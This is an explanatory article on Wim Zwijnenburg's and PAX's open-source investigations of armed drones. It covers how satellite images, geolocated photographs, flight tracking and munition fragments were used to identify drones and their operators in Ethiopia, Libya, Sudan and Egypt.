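# Wim Zwijnenburg's open-source investigations of military drones

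## Who Zwijnenburg is and what a drone investigation has to establish

Wim Zwijnenburg is a researcher and campaigner at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. He leads its work on humanitarian disarmament, the effort to restrict weapons because of what they do to civilians. Much of that work concerns armed drones. Zwijnenburg investigates them mainly through open sources, meaning satellite images, social media posts, flight-tracking data and other material that anyone can obtain or buy. He uses these sources to try to establish which drones have arrived in a war, which airfields they use and whom they harm.

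Drones are only part of his work. An older Peace Insight profile, *Wim Zwijnenburg*, mentions research in Iraq on depleted uranium munitions and work on the toxic remnants of the war in Syria. His contributor page at the International Committee of the Red Cross, also titled *Wim Zwijnenburg*, lists fieldwork in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine and reports on how those conflicts affected public health and the environment. He has also written for years for Bellingcat, a collective that publishes open-source investigations. Of the ten articles at the top of his list there, three are about drones and the rest are about oil spills, polluted rivers, dying date palms and similar damage. The two subjects share a method, since satellite images of an oil slick and a drone hangar can come from the same company. News agencies such as Reuters also ask him to interpret images.

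### The campaign behind the research

PAX has documented the use and spread of armed drones since 2012, according to its project page, *Armed drones*. It publishes the results in reports that each cover one region or war. *Remote Horizons* (Kurpershoek, Muñoz Valdez and Zwijnenburg, 2021) covers North Africa, the Sahel and the Horn of Africa. *A Laboratory of Drone Warfare* covers Syria, and *Between terror strikes and targeted killings* (2023) covers Iraq. Other reports cover Yemen and Ukraine.

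The research serves a campaign by PAX, which wants every state that uses armed drones to explain the legal basis for its strikes, take all possible measures against civilian harm, investigate when harm occurs and give victims access to courts and reparation. PAX also wants tighter export controls. It has taken these demands to the United Nations, where it organised events around the General Assembly's disarmament committee and the Human Rights Council.

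From 2015 to 2021 PAX also coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society groups. *Wim Zwijnenburg*, a profile in the Dutch foreign affairs magazine Clingendael Spectator, names him as the forum's coordinator. In April 2016 the forum adopted a joint Call to Action in Brussels (European Forum on Armed Drones, 2016). The call's signatories included Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties of air strikes, and the legal charity Reprieve. Among other things, they asked all states to join a global debate on stricter control of drone transfers.

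Zwijnenburg both gathers evidence and argues from it, which is a good reason to check the evidence separately from the argument. He argues openly. "States are too passive and seem to lack any sense of urgency," he said when PAX published *Violent Skies*, its report on Yemen and Ukraine.

### Why outsiders have to investigate

Governments mostly do not announce which drones they buy or what they hit, so investigators have to resort to methods such as measuring wings in satellite images. By early 2021, Kurpershoek and colleagues had found drone operations in at least 20 states across the African regions they studied, with armed drones in at least nine. The states that used armed drones did not systematically give the grounds for their strikes, publish the number and identity of the casualties, or disclose whether they had investigated any deaths. They tended to disclose selectively, announcing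 that they had targeted a particular person or group but withholding the number of dead, sometimes citing national security.

Purchases are just as obscure. An Ethiopian air force general told local media in November 2020 that his service had modern drones and its own crews to fly them. He did not say who had built them, a question Zwijnenburg took up in Bellingcat's *Is Ethiopia Flying Iranian-Made Armed Drones?* (2021). In April 2026, Dziadosz, McNicholas and K reported for Reuters on new drones in eastern Libya. The Libyan force that held the airfield, the Chinese and Turkish governments and both suspected manufacturers did not respond to their detailed questions.

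Even when officials comment, their account may be wrong. Bellingcat's *The War You're Not Allowed to See* (2026) compared statements by authorities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with open sources on Iranian drone attacks there. The authorities had played down damage or misdescribed interceptions in several prominent incidents, and had not acknowledged some successful strikes.

Investigators could establish many of the facts by visiting the site, but armed forces often use drones in places that are hard to reach, and fighting or official restrictions can keep reporters and human rights workers out. The missing facts also matter legally, because the laws of war forbid attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from military targets, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. People outside the chain of command can't apply either test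 without knowing who fired, what they fired at, and who died.

### The aircraft

How much an outsider can see depends largely on the drone's size. NATO sorts drones into three classes by weight. The lightest, under 150 kilograms, take off from a hand or a rail and leave very little for a satellite to find. Those above 600 kilograms can stay up for 24 hours or more, and they need a runway. Satellite images show the runway, along with its hangars and ground control station, the cabin or container with antennas from which a crew flies the aircraft.

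Most of the drones in Zwijnenburg's investigations use runways, and a handful of types keep coming back:

- Wing Loong I and Wing Loong II (China). The Wing Loong II is the later and larger model, with a wingspan of just over 20 metres. The UAE has flown it over Yemen and Libya, as Zwijnenburg described in Bellingcat's *Are Emirati Armed Drones Supporting Ethiopia from an Eritrean Air Base?* (2020).
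- Feilong-1 (China). This surveillance and attack drone resembles the Wing Loong II in size and body shape but has a different wing. Few photographs of it are public.
- CH-95 (China). It can strike at a distance of up to 200 kilometres, according to Reuters, which identified three of them at an airport in Sudan. A report carried by allAfrica in January 2025 gave the drones at that airport another name, FH-95.
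- Mohajer-6 (Iran). Qods Aviation Industries has produced this fairly light drone since 2018, according to IISS's *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Its wingspan is about 10 metres, and it can carry missiles and bombs.
- Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey). The Istanbul company Baykar makes this light, widely exported drone, whose tail sits on two parallel booms.
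- Akinci (Turkey). Baykar's larger, long-range model carries nearly three times the payload of a Wing Loong II and flies higher.

One-way attack drones, often called kamikaze or suicide drones, leave different evidence because they fly into the target and explode instead of returning to be parked outside a hangar. Iran's Shahed 136 is a widely copied example.

### Eight questions, in order

An investigation of an armed drone has to answer up to eight questions:

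1. Is there a drone at the site?
2. What type is it?
3. Is it armed?
4. Is it flying?
5. Who operates it?
6. Who supplied it?
7. Did it carry out a particular strike?
8. Whom did the strike harm?

Answering one question does little to settle the next, as an invented case shows. A government is fighting rebels in a desert province. On Monday a satellite image of its main airfield shows an aircraft with long, thin wings beside a cabin with two antennas. On Thursday an explosion kills nine people at a market 150 kilometres away, and the rebels blame a foreign drone.

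The cabin makes it likely that the aircraft is a drone and not a light plane. Its 20-metre wingspan fits both the Wing Loong II and the American MQ-9 Reaper. If a sharper image shows that it is a Wing Loong II, it could carry missiles, but it may have only a camera, and it is hard to see from above what hangs under a wing. A photograph taken on the ground that clearly shows a missile on the drone would establish that it is armed. It may still have spent the week parked with a broken engine. If further images show it in a new position each day and once on the runway, it probably flies.

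An investigation has to establish who flies the drone and who supplied it. The airfield belongs to the government, but an ally could have sent a crew with the aircraft or could be renting part of the base. A Chinese design doesn't prove that the drone came directly from China, because an earlier buyer could have passed it on.

The attack on the market remains to be explained. The government also has fighter jets that can reach the town just as easily. A fragment from a type of missile that the drone carries and the jets do not would narrow down the possible sources a great deal, though a second drone of the same type, at another base, could have fired it. The fragment would not show whether the nine dead were traders or fighters. An investigator needs accounts from relatives and witnesses, as well as hospital records, to establish that.

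Investigators use "attribution" to mean establishing who operated the drone that carried out a strike, as distinct from who built or supplied it. They describe a drone as "consistent with" a type, such as the Wing Loong II, when it fits that type but the evidence does not rule out every other. In his 2020 article, Zwijnenburg used the phrase for drones at an Emirati base in Eritrea, then wrote that the images confirmed only their presence there.

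### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigators usually answer their early questions with satellite images. The value of these images depends on their resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At half a metre per pixel, the wingspan of a Wing Loong II covers about 40 pixels and that of a Mohajer-6 about 20, which is enough to tell the two apart, while a missile one metre long covers only two. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to identify a drone, but a series of them can show roughly when a hangar was built. A single image shows only one moment, so it can't establish whether a drone missing from its parking place is in the air, under a roof or in another country.

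Investigators can also lose access to commercial satellite images if the seller withholds them. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely. The US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet lifted the restrictions after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

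Photographs and videos from the ground show a drone from the side, including its nose, landing gear, tail and the weapons under its wings, and occasionally they show the screens inside a control station. Soldiers and officials post many of these images themselves. To use an image as evidence, an investigator first has to geolocate it, which means working out where it was taken by matching buildings, roads, hills or runway markings to maps and satellite images. The grainy black-and-white footage that drones themselves record is harder to place, and Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, describes a "brute force" method of searching a whole city or region until something matches. The investigator also has to work out when the image was taken. The date a photograph first appeared online is the latest it could have been taken, but it may be much older.

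Flight tracking helps mostly with supply. Many aircraft broadcast their identity and position, and enthusiasts with receivers log the signals. In July and August 2021, trackers noticed Iranian cargo aircraft at several Ethiopian airports, just as questions arose about Iranian drones in Ethiopia. The timing was suggestive, but Bellingcat could not say what the aircraft carried, because tracking data does not show cargo. Military crews can also switch off their transmitters.

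Munition remnants, the pieces of a bomb or missile left after a strike, are the best physical link between an explosion and a type of drone. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Identifying the Drone-Launched Munitions Used in Ethiopian Air Strikes*, from Amnesty International's digital investigations team, explains that the brackets holding the fins to a missile's body, and the pattern of their screws, differ from one munition to another and tend to survive the blast. In Ethiopia each type of drone had so far appeared with only one weapon, so a fragment that identified the weapon also pointed to the drone. In wars where several aircraft can carry the same munition, or where old stocks are in circulation, a fragment identifies only the weapon. Investigators also need to know who found the remnant, where, and whether anyone had moved it.

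Investigators also get tips from diplomats, intelligence officials, soldiers and airport workers, who sometimes know exactly what an investigator is after but will talk only anonymously. Their information can be right, but it is not open-source evidence, because readers cannot check it. It is most useful as a hint about where to look. In December 2021, anonymous Western diplomats voiced concern in the New York Times about Turkish drones in Ethiopia. At that point, according to PAX's *Turkish Drones Join Ethiopia's war, Satellite Imagery Confirms*, there was no verifiable picture of one in the country. A commercial satellite image then provided it. Readers cannot check confidential documents either. Dziadosz and colleagues drew on an unpublished draft by United Nations experts for their report on Libya, and readers must rely on Reuters for what the draft contains.

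## Identifying a drone at an airbase: Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

War broke out in Ethiopia's northern Tigray region on 4 November 2020 between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ran the region. Within two weeks, Tigrayan officials were blaming foreign drones for some of the attacks on them. Using images from the first 14 months of the war, Zwijnenburg and PAX identified four types of armed drone at three airfields, one in neighbouring Eritrea and two in Ethiopia. Zwijnenburg wrote Bellingcat's article on the Ethiopian airport at Semera. The Voice of America (VOA) report *Expert* names him as the analyst of the images from Assab in Eritrea. PAX published the findings from Harar Meda, the Ethiopian air force's main base, on its blog.

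The investigations follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Start from a claim. An official, a fighter or a flight tracker reports that a drone has arrived or attacked.
2. Choose the base and the dates. The need for a runway usually leaves only a few candidates. A cargo flight or a new hangar narrows the dates.
3. Obtain images. Investigators follow construction on free Sentinel-2 images, and buy or request sharper ones of the aircraft from companies such as Planet Labs, Airbus and Maxar.
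4. Measure the wingspan and length.
5. Eliminate the types that do not fit.
6. Compare the shape of the aircraft, and the antennas, trucks and containers around it, with known examples.
7. Look for independent photographs, preferably from the ground, and geolocate them.
8. State how confident the identification is and which alternatives remain.

### Measuring in pixels

An analyst measures a parked drone's wingspan by marking both wingtips on the image and counting the pixels between them. At 0.5 metres per pixel, the resolution of the best image from Semera, a 10-metre wing, for example, would cover 20 pixels and a 12-metre wing would cover 24. Each wingtip pixel is part wing and part tarmac, so the analyst can easily be one pixel out at each end, which adds up to a metre. The 10-metre wing could then measure between 9 and 11 metres and the 12-metre wing between 11 and 13, so a reading of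 11 metres would fit both. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the same errors total only 60 centimetres, and the ranges no longer touch. At 10 metres per pixel, the sharpest resolution Sentinel-2 offers, the whole drone is only about one pixel wide.

The table gives the dimensions that Bellingcat and PAX used, converted into pixels at 0.5 metres per pixel. The Mohajer-6 figures are for the aircraft at Semera.

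| Type | Wingspan | Length | Wingspan in pixels | Length in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajer-6 (Iran) | 10 m | 6 m | 20 | 12 |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 12 m | 6.5 m | 24 | 13 |
| Wing Loong I (China) | 14 m | 9 m | 28 | 18 |
| Wing Loong II (China) | just over 20 m | not given | just over 40 | not given |
| Karayel (Turkey), Yaoying II (China) | similar to Mohajer-6 | similar to Mohajer-6 | about 20 | about 12 |

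Length reliably distinguishes a Wing Loong I from a TB2, because the Wing Loong I is five pixels longer. A TB2 is only one pixel longer than a Mohajer-6, which is too little to tell them apart by length.

The problem in the last row is harder to solve, because an analyst cannot distinguish two types of nearly the same size even with a perfect measurement. If a lookalike's wing were half a metre longer than a Mohajer-6's, the difference would be one pixel. The analyst must then rely on the nose, tail and landing gear, which are hard to make out at this resolution. Investigators therefore need ground photographs or recognisable equipment even when the measurements fit well.

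### Assab, November 2020

On 15 November 2020 Getachew Reda, an adviser to Tigray's regional president, made the unusually specific claim on Twitter that Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, was using Emirati drones based at Assab. The UAE had run an air base there since 2015 for its war in Yemen, so Zwijnenburg knew where to look.

A Planet Labs image showed a drone with the wingspan of a Wing Loong II, which the UAE had acquired in 2017. The similarly sized MQ-9 Reaper was unlikely, because the United States had only just approved its sale to the UAE.

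The history of the base supported the same conclusion. An image from 2015 showed what was probably a Wing Loong I, and Sentinel-2 images showed that two drone hangars went up around April 2018 and a third by November 2019. Three crates now stood next to the hangars. An open-source investigator who posts as Obretix had noticed similar crates at an Egyptian base with Wing Loong IIs. Bellingcat also found similar crates at a base in Iraq that hosted American drones, so the crates at Assab suggest that someone had shipped drones there but are weak evidence of which type.

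None of this evidence showed that drones had flown over Tigray. Ethiopia had MiG-23 and Sukhoi-27 jets and attack helicopters that could have carried out the strikes, and a video on Facebook appeared to show jets near Mekelle, the regional capital. Bellingcat concluded that the Tigrayan claims were possible but improbable. "It's true that there are Emirati drones based in Eritrea," Zwijnenburg told VOA, but he had found no indication that the Emiratis were flying them in Ethiopia.

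The evidence was too weak to call drone use "improbable". Ethiopia could have used the jets instead of drones, but that does not show that it did. Investigators also had little chance of finding traces of a drone in a region largely cut off from telephones and the press.

The drone shelters at Assab were gone by 5 February 2021, according to Planet Labs images described in the Associated Press article *UAE dismantles Eritrea base as it pulls back after Yemen war*. Binnie's *UAE withdraws forces from Eritrea base*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, counted three missing shelters that long-endurance drones had used. The UAE was already pulling back from Yemen, so it had reason to dismantle the base whether or not its drones had flown over Tigray.

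The best support for the Tigrayan claim came in December 2021. The Irish Times' *Foreign drones tip the balance in Ethiopia’s civil war*, a reprint of a New York Times report, cites a Western official and a former Ethiopian official who said that Emirati drones destroyed Tigrayan artillery and weapons depots at the start of the war, and that the strikes stopped in January 2021 under American pressure. It does not say which base the drones used. Responsible Statecraft's *How foreign drone intervention and more turned tide for Abiy in Ethiopia* (2021) names Assab, noting that the drones disappeared from Tigray's skies when the Emiratis left the base, but calls the evidence circumstantial.

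Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, who write the blog Oryx and identify military equipment from images, wrote in *Recap* (2022) that no evidence had ever supported the claim about drone flights from Assab. They did not rule out such flights, since drones might explain some precise early strikes on missile launchers and heavy rocket systems. Capital Ethiopia (2024) still treated the claim as uncertain. The two officials' testimony makes the claim a good deal more likely than it looked in November 2020, but open sources have not proved it.

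### Semera, August 2021

At Semera, the photographs came before the satellite image. On 3 August 2021, several pro-government Facebook pages posted pictures of Prime Minister Abiy at an airport with military officers. Social media users identified the location as Semera, the capital of the Afar region, which borders Tigray. Bellingcat and a flight tracker who posts as Gerjon independently geolocated the pictures to Semera's airport. The pictures showed a ground control station behind Abiy, with an aircraft beside it.

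Zwijnenburg then obtained a Planet Labs image from 2 August at 0.5 metres per pixel. It showed two aircraft near the control station, each with a wingspan of 10 metres and a length of 6 metres. A Boeing 737 stood a little further off, in the same position as the government jet in the photographs. The jet links the satellite image to the photographs and suggests that the visit had begun by 2 August, although Bellingcat dates the photographs to 3 August.

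Zwijnenburg set aside the Wing Loong II, the TB2 and two other Chinese types, the CH-4 and CH-5, because the aircraft's wings were too short. The TB2 was the closest in size, but it would have matched only with the largest measuring error in the illustration above. A second, blurrier satellite image from 5 August, with a resolution of 0.8 metres, showed that one of the aircraft had moved closer to the airport building but gave no more detail about its shape.

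Some similar-looking drones remained possible matches. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), in *Iranian Mohajer-6 Drones Spotted In Ethiopia*, had already published their identification on 11 August, six days before Zwijnenburg's article. They thought the size and shape in the satellite image were enough to rule out the Yaoying II. Zwijnenburg was more cautious because he considered the measurements of the Yaoying II and the Karayel similar to those of the aircraft at Semera, and the satellite image too unclear to identify the exact model.

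He therefore went back to the Facebook album. Two photographs showed different parts of the drones in the background, and by aligning them he pieced together the curved nose, the landing gear and a tail fin. The result matched the Mohajer-6 better than either lookalike. Zwijnenburg had used an image enhancement service on the photographs, so the match calls for some caution, because enhancement can add detail that the camera never recorded.

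A photograph taken inside the control station provided evidence that did not depend on the aircraft's outline. It showed a screen with a drone's video feed, whose crosshair and display of latitude and longitude matched those in drone footage broadcast by an Iranian news channel in 2019. Zwijnenburg compared the screen with public footage from Chinese, Turkish, American and other Iranian drones and found no other close match. Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024) later explained how to use the same kind of clue to identify much smaller aircraft.

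Mitzer and Oliemans relied even more on the control station. They recognised the Mercedes-Benz truck, a distinctive white antenna, the two doors to separate control rooms and the buttons and dials on the panels. The station also appeared to run Windows 7, which they considered consistent with an Iranian origin because an older Iranian station had run Windows XP. As far as they knew, Chinese control stations had a different layout. Their agreement with Zwijnenburg adds some support, but the two findings are not independent. They thanked him for his help, and both articles used Planet Labs images and photographs from the same visit.

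Zwijnenburg found a "strong indication" of drones consistent with the Mohajer-6, seemingly armed with missiles, but said he would need better images to be conclusive. On 29 October the US Treasury said that the Qods Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had supplied lethal drones to Ethiopia. The statement, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions IRGC Drone Program*, supports the view that the drones were Iranian, although it does not identify the model or include evidence.

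The aircraft were harder to follow after that. Informal sources told PAX that malfunctions had put them out of action for a while. Planet Labs images from September and October seemed to show them back on the tarmac, but PAX called the resolution less than optimal. In early December a Mohajer-6 appeared at Harar Meda. Mitzer and Oliemans could not say in *Iranian Mohajer-6 UCAVs Deploy To Harar Meda Air Base In Ethiopia* whether it was one of the two from Semera or a new delivery, because aircraft of the same type look alike from above.

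### Harar Meda, November 2021

The first hint of Chinese armed drones in Ethiopia came in early September 2021, when Oryx noticed a model of a Wing Loong I in front of the air force commander, Yilma Merdassa, during an interview. Gerjon then spotted a large Antonov cargo plane on a satellite image of Harar Meda from 17 September. The plane had flown from Chengdu, China, where the Wing Loong I is made, via Islamabad, according to Axumawian's *Tigray War*, a repost of an Oryx article.

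Earlier that September, Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) had written that China had contributed only a few commercial models to Ethiopia's drone fleet, but by the middle of the month they reported that Ethiopia had bought three Wing Loong Is. In early November, photographs of a Wing Loong I appeared online, supposedly from Mekelle, but PAX could not verify where they came from.

Sources had told PAX that Harar Meda would probably be the main base. PAX made a time-lapse of Planet Labs images and found that work had begun in early September on an apron (a paved aircraft parking area) beside a blue hangar south of the airport. It then ordered several images from Airbus. The one from 2 November showed an aircraft 9 metres long, with a 14-metre wingspan, outside the blue hangar. A blurrier image from 11 November showed an aircraft of the same size south-west of the hangar.

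PAX wrote that the images confirmed the presence of Wing Loongs. PAX had no ground photograph from the base, so the measurements would not have justified the word "confirmed" without the earlier clues. But two images taken nine days apart make a measurement error less likely, and the model, the cargo flight and the pictures said to be from Mekelle all pointed to the same type.

In *Satellite Images Show Ethiopia’s Expanding Drone Buildup*, Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) treated the satellite pictures mostly as confirmation of their earlier reporting. They also wrote that the military had hurried the three drones into a nearby hangar on delivery to keep them out of sight.

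### Harar Meda, December 2021

Inconclusive evidence of Turkish drones had been accumulating since the summer. In October Tigrayans gave a journalist a photograph of fragments from a MAM-L, a missile that the TB2 carries, but nobody could independently establish where the photograph was taken. Gerjon received a video, supposedly shot near Harar Meda, of an aircraft that looked convincingly like a TB2. The video showed no landmarks that could be used to confirm the location. The geospatial analyst Chris Biggers found an object of about the right size in an October satellite image of the base, but the image was not sharp enough to identify it.

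A Planet Labs image from 9 December 2021 finally showed an aircraft beside a hangar at the centre of the base. Its 12-metre wingspan and 6.5-metre length matched the TB2's.

PAX also examined three green containers near the aircraft. Two had the dimensions of a TB2 control station, 2.2 by 5.9 metres, but PAX noted that shipping containers are about the same size. A standard 20-foot container is about 2.4 by 6.1 metres, and the difference of some 20 centimetres in each direction is less than half a pixel in an image with 0.5-metre resolution. PAX still thought the containers were very likely control stations because of where they stood. One container was there at first and two more were present from 22 November, which PAX took as a possible sign of additional drones, although containers full of spare parts would look the same from above.

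An anonymous source also sent PAX a video, supposedly filmed in the town of Karakore on 11 November. PAX could not confirm the place or date. Timmi Allen of Bellingcat enhanced the footage, which made a double tail and a rounded fuselage easier to see. A Mohajer-6 looks similar, so experts PAX consulted compared the aircraft's proportions in pixels with those of a TB2 and found that they matched.

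By the dimensions in the table, a TB2's wingspan is about 1.85 times its length and a Mohajer-6's about 1.67 times. This ratio is useful when an aircraft is filmed against the sky, with nothing to show its scale, but the viewing angle can distort it. Wings turned about 25 degrees away from the camera look a tenth shorter, which is enough to give a TB2 the proportions of a Mohajer-6.

### What Ethiopia later showed

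On 6 January 2022 Mitzer and Oliemans still described Ethiopia's purchase of Turkish drones as reported but unconfirmed. Footage on Ethiopian state television later confirmed it. AFP's *Ethiopia Shows Off Combat Drones At Military Ceremony* describes footage from a graduation of military pilots in which a drone expert recognised a TB2 and a Wing Loong I. Binnie reports in *Ethiopia displays UAVs* that a documentary released on 2 May 2023 showed four TB2s inside a recognisable hangar at Harar Meda and two more at Bahir Dar, 370 kilometres to the north. The documentary also briefly showed a larger drone in flight that appeared to be a Wing Loong.

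The documentary did not show the Iranian drones, so the Semera identification lacks the same kind of confirmation. Flying Wings' *Ethiopia’s Airpower Exposed*, an aviation enthusiast's account of the January 2026 air show at Harar Meda, lists the Mohajer-6 in Ethiopia's fleet but does not describe one on display.

The broadcasts also did not show who had owned the Wing Loongs at Harar Meda in late 2021. Mitzer and Oliemans counted nine: three that Ethiopia had received from China in September, and six that the UAE had sent in November with its own operators. Citizen Evidence Lab thought in February 2022 that Ethiopia's Wing Loongs had most likely come from the UAE. The New Arab's *Satellite images reveal 'UAE supplying Ethiopian government with arms'* (2021) reported that Al Jazeera had found more than 90 flights between an Emirati base and Harar Meda. This fits a large Emirati supply effort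 but does not show which flights, if any, carried drones. Zwijnenburg supplied Oryx with an image of two Wing Loong I drones at the base in late November, but their size could not show who owned them, because an Ethiopian one and an Emirati one would both measure 14 by 9 metres.

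## Establishing whether a drone is in use and who operates it: Libya and Sudan

The question of who owns and flies a drone came up in Libya before it did in Ethiopia, and over far more strikes. In the Libyan civil war that began in 2014, Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army (LNA), based in the east, fought the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. By 2019 both sides carried out most of their air attacks with drones. In *Remote Horizons*, Kurpershoek and colleagues reported that the LNA and its allies made about 850 drone strikes within a year, while the Tripoli side made 250 air strikes, an unknown number of them with drones. The LNA had Chinese-built Wing Loong IIs from the UAE, and Tripoli had TB2s from Turkey, which sent more when the LNA destroyed them.

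Kurpershoek and colleagues thought it unlikely that either Libyan side flew these aircraft unaided, because crews need months of technical and simulator training and neither side was known to have such skills. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and it gets weaker with time because crews could have been trained during a war that lasted six years.

The combatants' statements did little to establish who operated the drones. Many strikes went unclaimed, and the LNA or the Tripoli government sometimes claimed an attack that a foreign state had carried out. In 2017 the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya wrote that the UAE had supplied the LNA's Wing Loongs and "most probably" operated them. In another report, quoted in Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report*, the panel was investigating their probable use "by the LNA, or by a third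 party in support of the LNA". It had identified a missile that only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE used, which narrowed down the supplier but did not show who operated the drones. The UAE has repeatedly denied giving the LNA military support.

### Signs that a drone is in use

A satellite image of a parked drone does not show whether it flew the day before. Investigators infer this from the drone's position and the equipment around it, but every sign they use has other possible explanations.

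| Sign | Why it suggests use | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on the runway | Crews have few other reasons to take it there | A ground test |
| Drone in different parking places | Someone moves it between images | Towing, or several drones of the same type |
| Loading equipment beside it | A crew may be fitting weapons | Maintenance or training |
| Control antennas | A crew could fly it from the base | Equipment that arrived early or stayed behind |
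| New hangars or shelters | Someone plans to keep aircraft there | Future deliveries, or other aircraft |

Antennas also suggest how far a crew can fly the drone. A ground antenna needs a direct line of sight to the aircraft, so flights beyond the horizon require a satellite link. The Akinci has one, but the TB2 does not. A satellite antenna beside a hangar is therefore a clue to the type of drone and its range, although it does not show where the drone went or whether it fired.

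### Al Khadim, Libya

Al Khadim is an LNA airbase in the desert about 100 kilometres east of Benghazi. The Wing Loong IIs were based there until 2020. In their April 2026 report for Reuters, Dziadosz and colleagues described at least three new drones at the base, seen in images from 2025.

One drone was of a type not previously seen in Libya. It stood outside a hangar between late April and July. A 3 May image from Vantor, the American satellite company formerly called Maxar, showed a drone of the same type on the runway. Zwijnenburg said the position on the runway suggested the drone was in use.

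The drone's measurements were consistent with a Wing Loong II, but Zwijnenburg thought it was more likely a Feilong-1 because of its wings. Jeremy Binnie of Janes and Joseph Dempsey of IISS agreed. They had little to compare it with, since Reuters could find no earlier satellite image of a Feilong-1.

The best supporting evidence is a shipment of drone parts that Italian authorities, acting on American intelligence, seized at a port in June 2024 on its way from China to Benghazi. UN experts inspected the parts and found them consistent with two Feilong-1s, according to the draft UN report that Reuters saw. China replied that the parts appeared to come from a scrapped model for rescue and disaster relief. The seizure makes the identification more plausible because it suggests that somebody had tried to send this type of drone to eastern Libya, but it does not show that a later shipment arrived.

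The drone's absence from later images is poor evidence that it had left. In November 2025 builders finished a shelter over the spot where it had stood, which Binnie said might explain why it no longer appeared. A truck carrying satellite equipment, which he thought was probably for piloting the aircraft, was still near the apron on 12 January 2026.

Dempsey alerted Reuters to two smaller drones in a Vantor image from 17 December. Their length, wingspan and twin-boom tail were consistent with the TB2, but manufacturers in China, the UAE and Belarus make similar-looking aircraft. The control equipment was more distinctive. Two units with double antennas had appeared in images between July and March, and all three experts agreed that these strongly suggested TB2s were operating in the area, though they could not rule out other models.

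Reuters could not determine who had supplied any of the drones, when they had arrived, or whether a state had asked the UN for an exemption from the embargo. Turkish officials had met Haftar and his son Saddam several times in 2025, but Reuters could not establish whether they had discussed drones. Baykar has sold the TB2 to the UAE and other buyers, so Turkey was not the only possible source.

It was just as unclear who was flying the drones. Anas El Gomati, who heads a Libyan think tank, said the LNA was not known to have the expertise. Russian forces were at the base, but the experts did not think they were flying the drones. Zwijnenburg said there was no record of Russia deploying a complete Chinese combat drone, and Baykar's chief executive had said in 2022 that the company would never supply Russia. Both points suggest that Russian crews were unlikely, but they are weak evidence. Turkish,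 Emirati or hired crews were all still possible, as were newly trained Libyan ones.

Later findings strengthened the case for the Turkish drones. The UN panel's report, released on 20 April 2026, described "identical" underground drone facilities under construction at Al Khadim and at two bases held by the Tripoli side. Binnie's *Libyan factions building matching UAV bunkers* (2026) reports that each could hold 12 or 13 aircraft. The panel said the facilities were designed for Bayraktar drones but did not name the state building the facilities. Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) lists Turkey among five states that the panel found in breach of the embargo, but that finding alone does not establish that Turkey delivered the drones at Al Khadim.

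Binnie (2026), in *Akinci UAVs deployed to eastern Libya*, also identified at least two Akincis at the base in a Vantor image from 8 August. A probable satellite antenna had appeared a day or two earlier in an area that already held control equipment for Baykar drones. Binnie dated the first of that equipment to 14–17 July 2025, five months before the image of the TB2s, and concluded that the aircraft had probably arrived well before December.

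This evidence makes Turkish support for the LNA much more likely than it looked in April. The alliances of 2020 were a poor guide here, since Turkey's TB2s helped defeat Haftar's attack on Tripoli that year. The crews at Al Khadim could still be Turkish or Libyan, and no comparable evidence has emerged about who supplied the probable Feilong-1.

### Nyala, Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In September 2025 Reuters reported on one-way attack drones near the airport at Nyala, an RSF stronghold in Darfur. The Independent carried the story as *Long-range ‘kamikaze’ drones seen in Sudan could alter course of the war* (2025), which describes a satellite image from 6 May 2025 showing launch equipment and 13 drones with triangular wings. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab supplied the images and the first analysis.

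The usual signs of activity do not apply to a drone that is not meant to return. The notable change here was that the drones had disappeared by 9 May, while the 16 launch platforms stayed visible until early September. The period in which the drones disappeared overlaps with a series of drone attacks on Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, between 3 and 9 May.

Port Sudan is about 1,600 kilometres from Nyala, and the RSF was not known to have drones with that range, so some analysts had suspected a launch site east of Sudan. Sudan accused the UAE of launching the attack from a base on the Red Sea, which the UAE denied. Zwijnenburg and Janes confirmed that drones like those at Nyala typically have a range of about 2,000 kilometres.

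That removes the main objection to a launch from Nyala but does not show that one took place. The RSF could have fired the drones at Port Sudan, fired them elsewhere or moved them under cover. The Yale researchers thought the drones were one of two Chinese models, but the outside experts could not confirm the manufacturer because Russian and Iranian companies make similar ones. The Yale researchers did not determine how the drones had reached Darfur.

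### East Oweinat, Egypt

East Oweinat is an airstrip among irrigated wheat fields in southern Egypt, about 60 kilometres from Sudan. In February 2026, The New York Times and Reuters reported on Akinci drones there. The Times article, *The Secret Egyptian Air Base Behind Sudan’s Drone War* (Walsh, Browne and colleagues, 2026), traces the airstrip's expansion back to 2018. By 2024 it had a second runway and about 17 hangars, so construction began long before the Akincis arrived.

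The equipment gives a better date for the deployment. Binnie reports in *Akinci UAV deployed to southern Egypt airbase* that a possible control station and a probable satellite antenna appeared between 17 and 21 July 2025, and that an Akinci was first visible on 3 August. On 21 July flight trackers followed a Turkish air force A400M transport from Tekirdağ-Çorlu, where Baykar has a major facility, until it switched off its transponder on the way to the base. A satellite image from the same day seems to show an A400M on the apron, and Egypt does not fly that type. Flight data can rarely be matched this well with imagery of the destination. The cargo is only inferred, from the appearance of the control equipment in the same few days.

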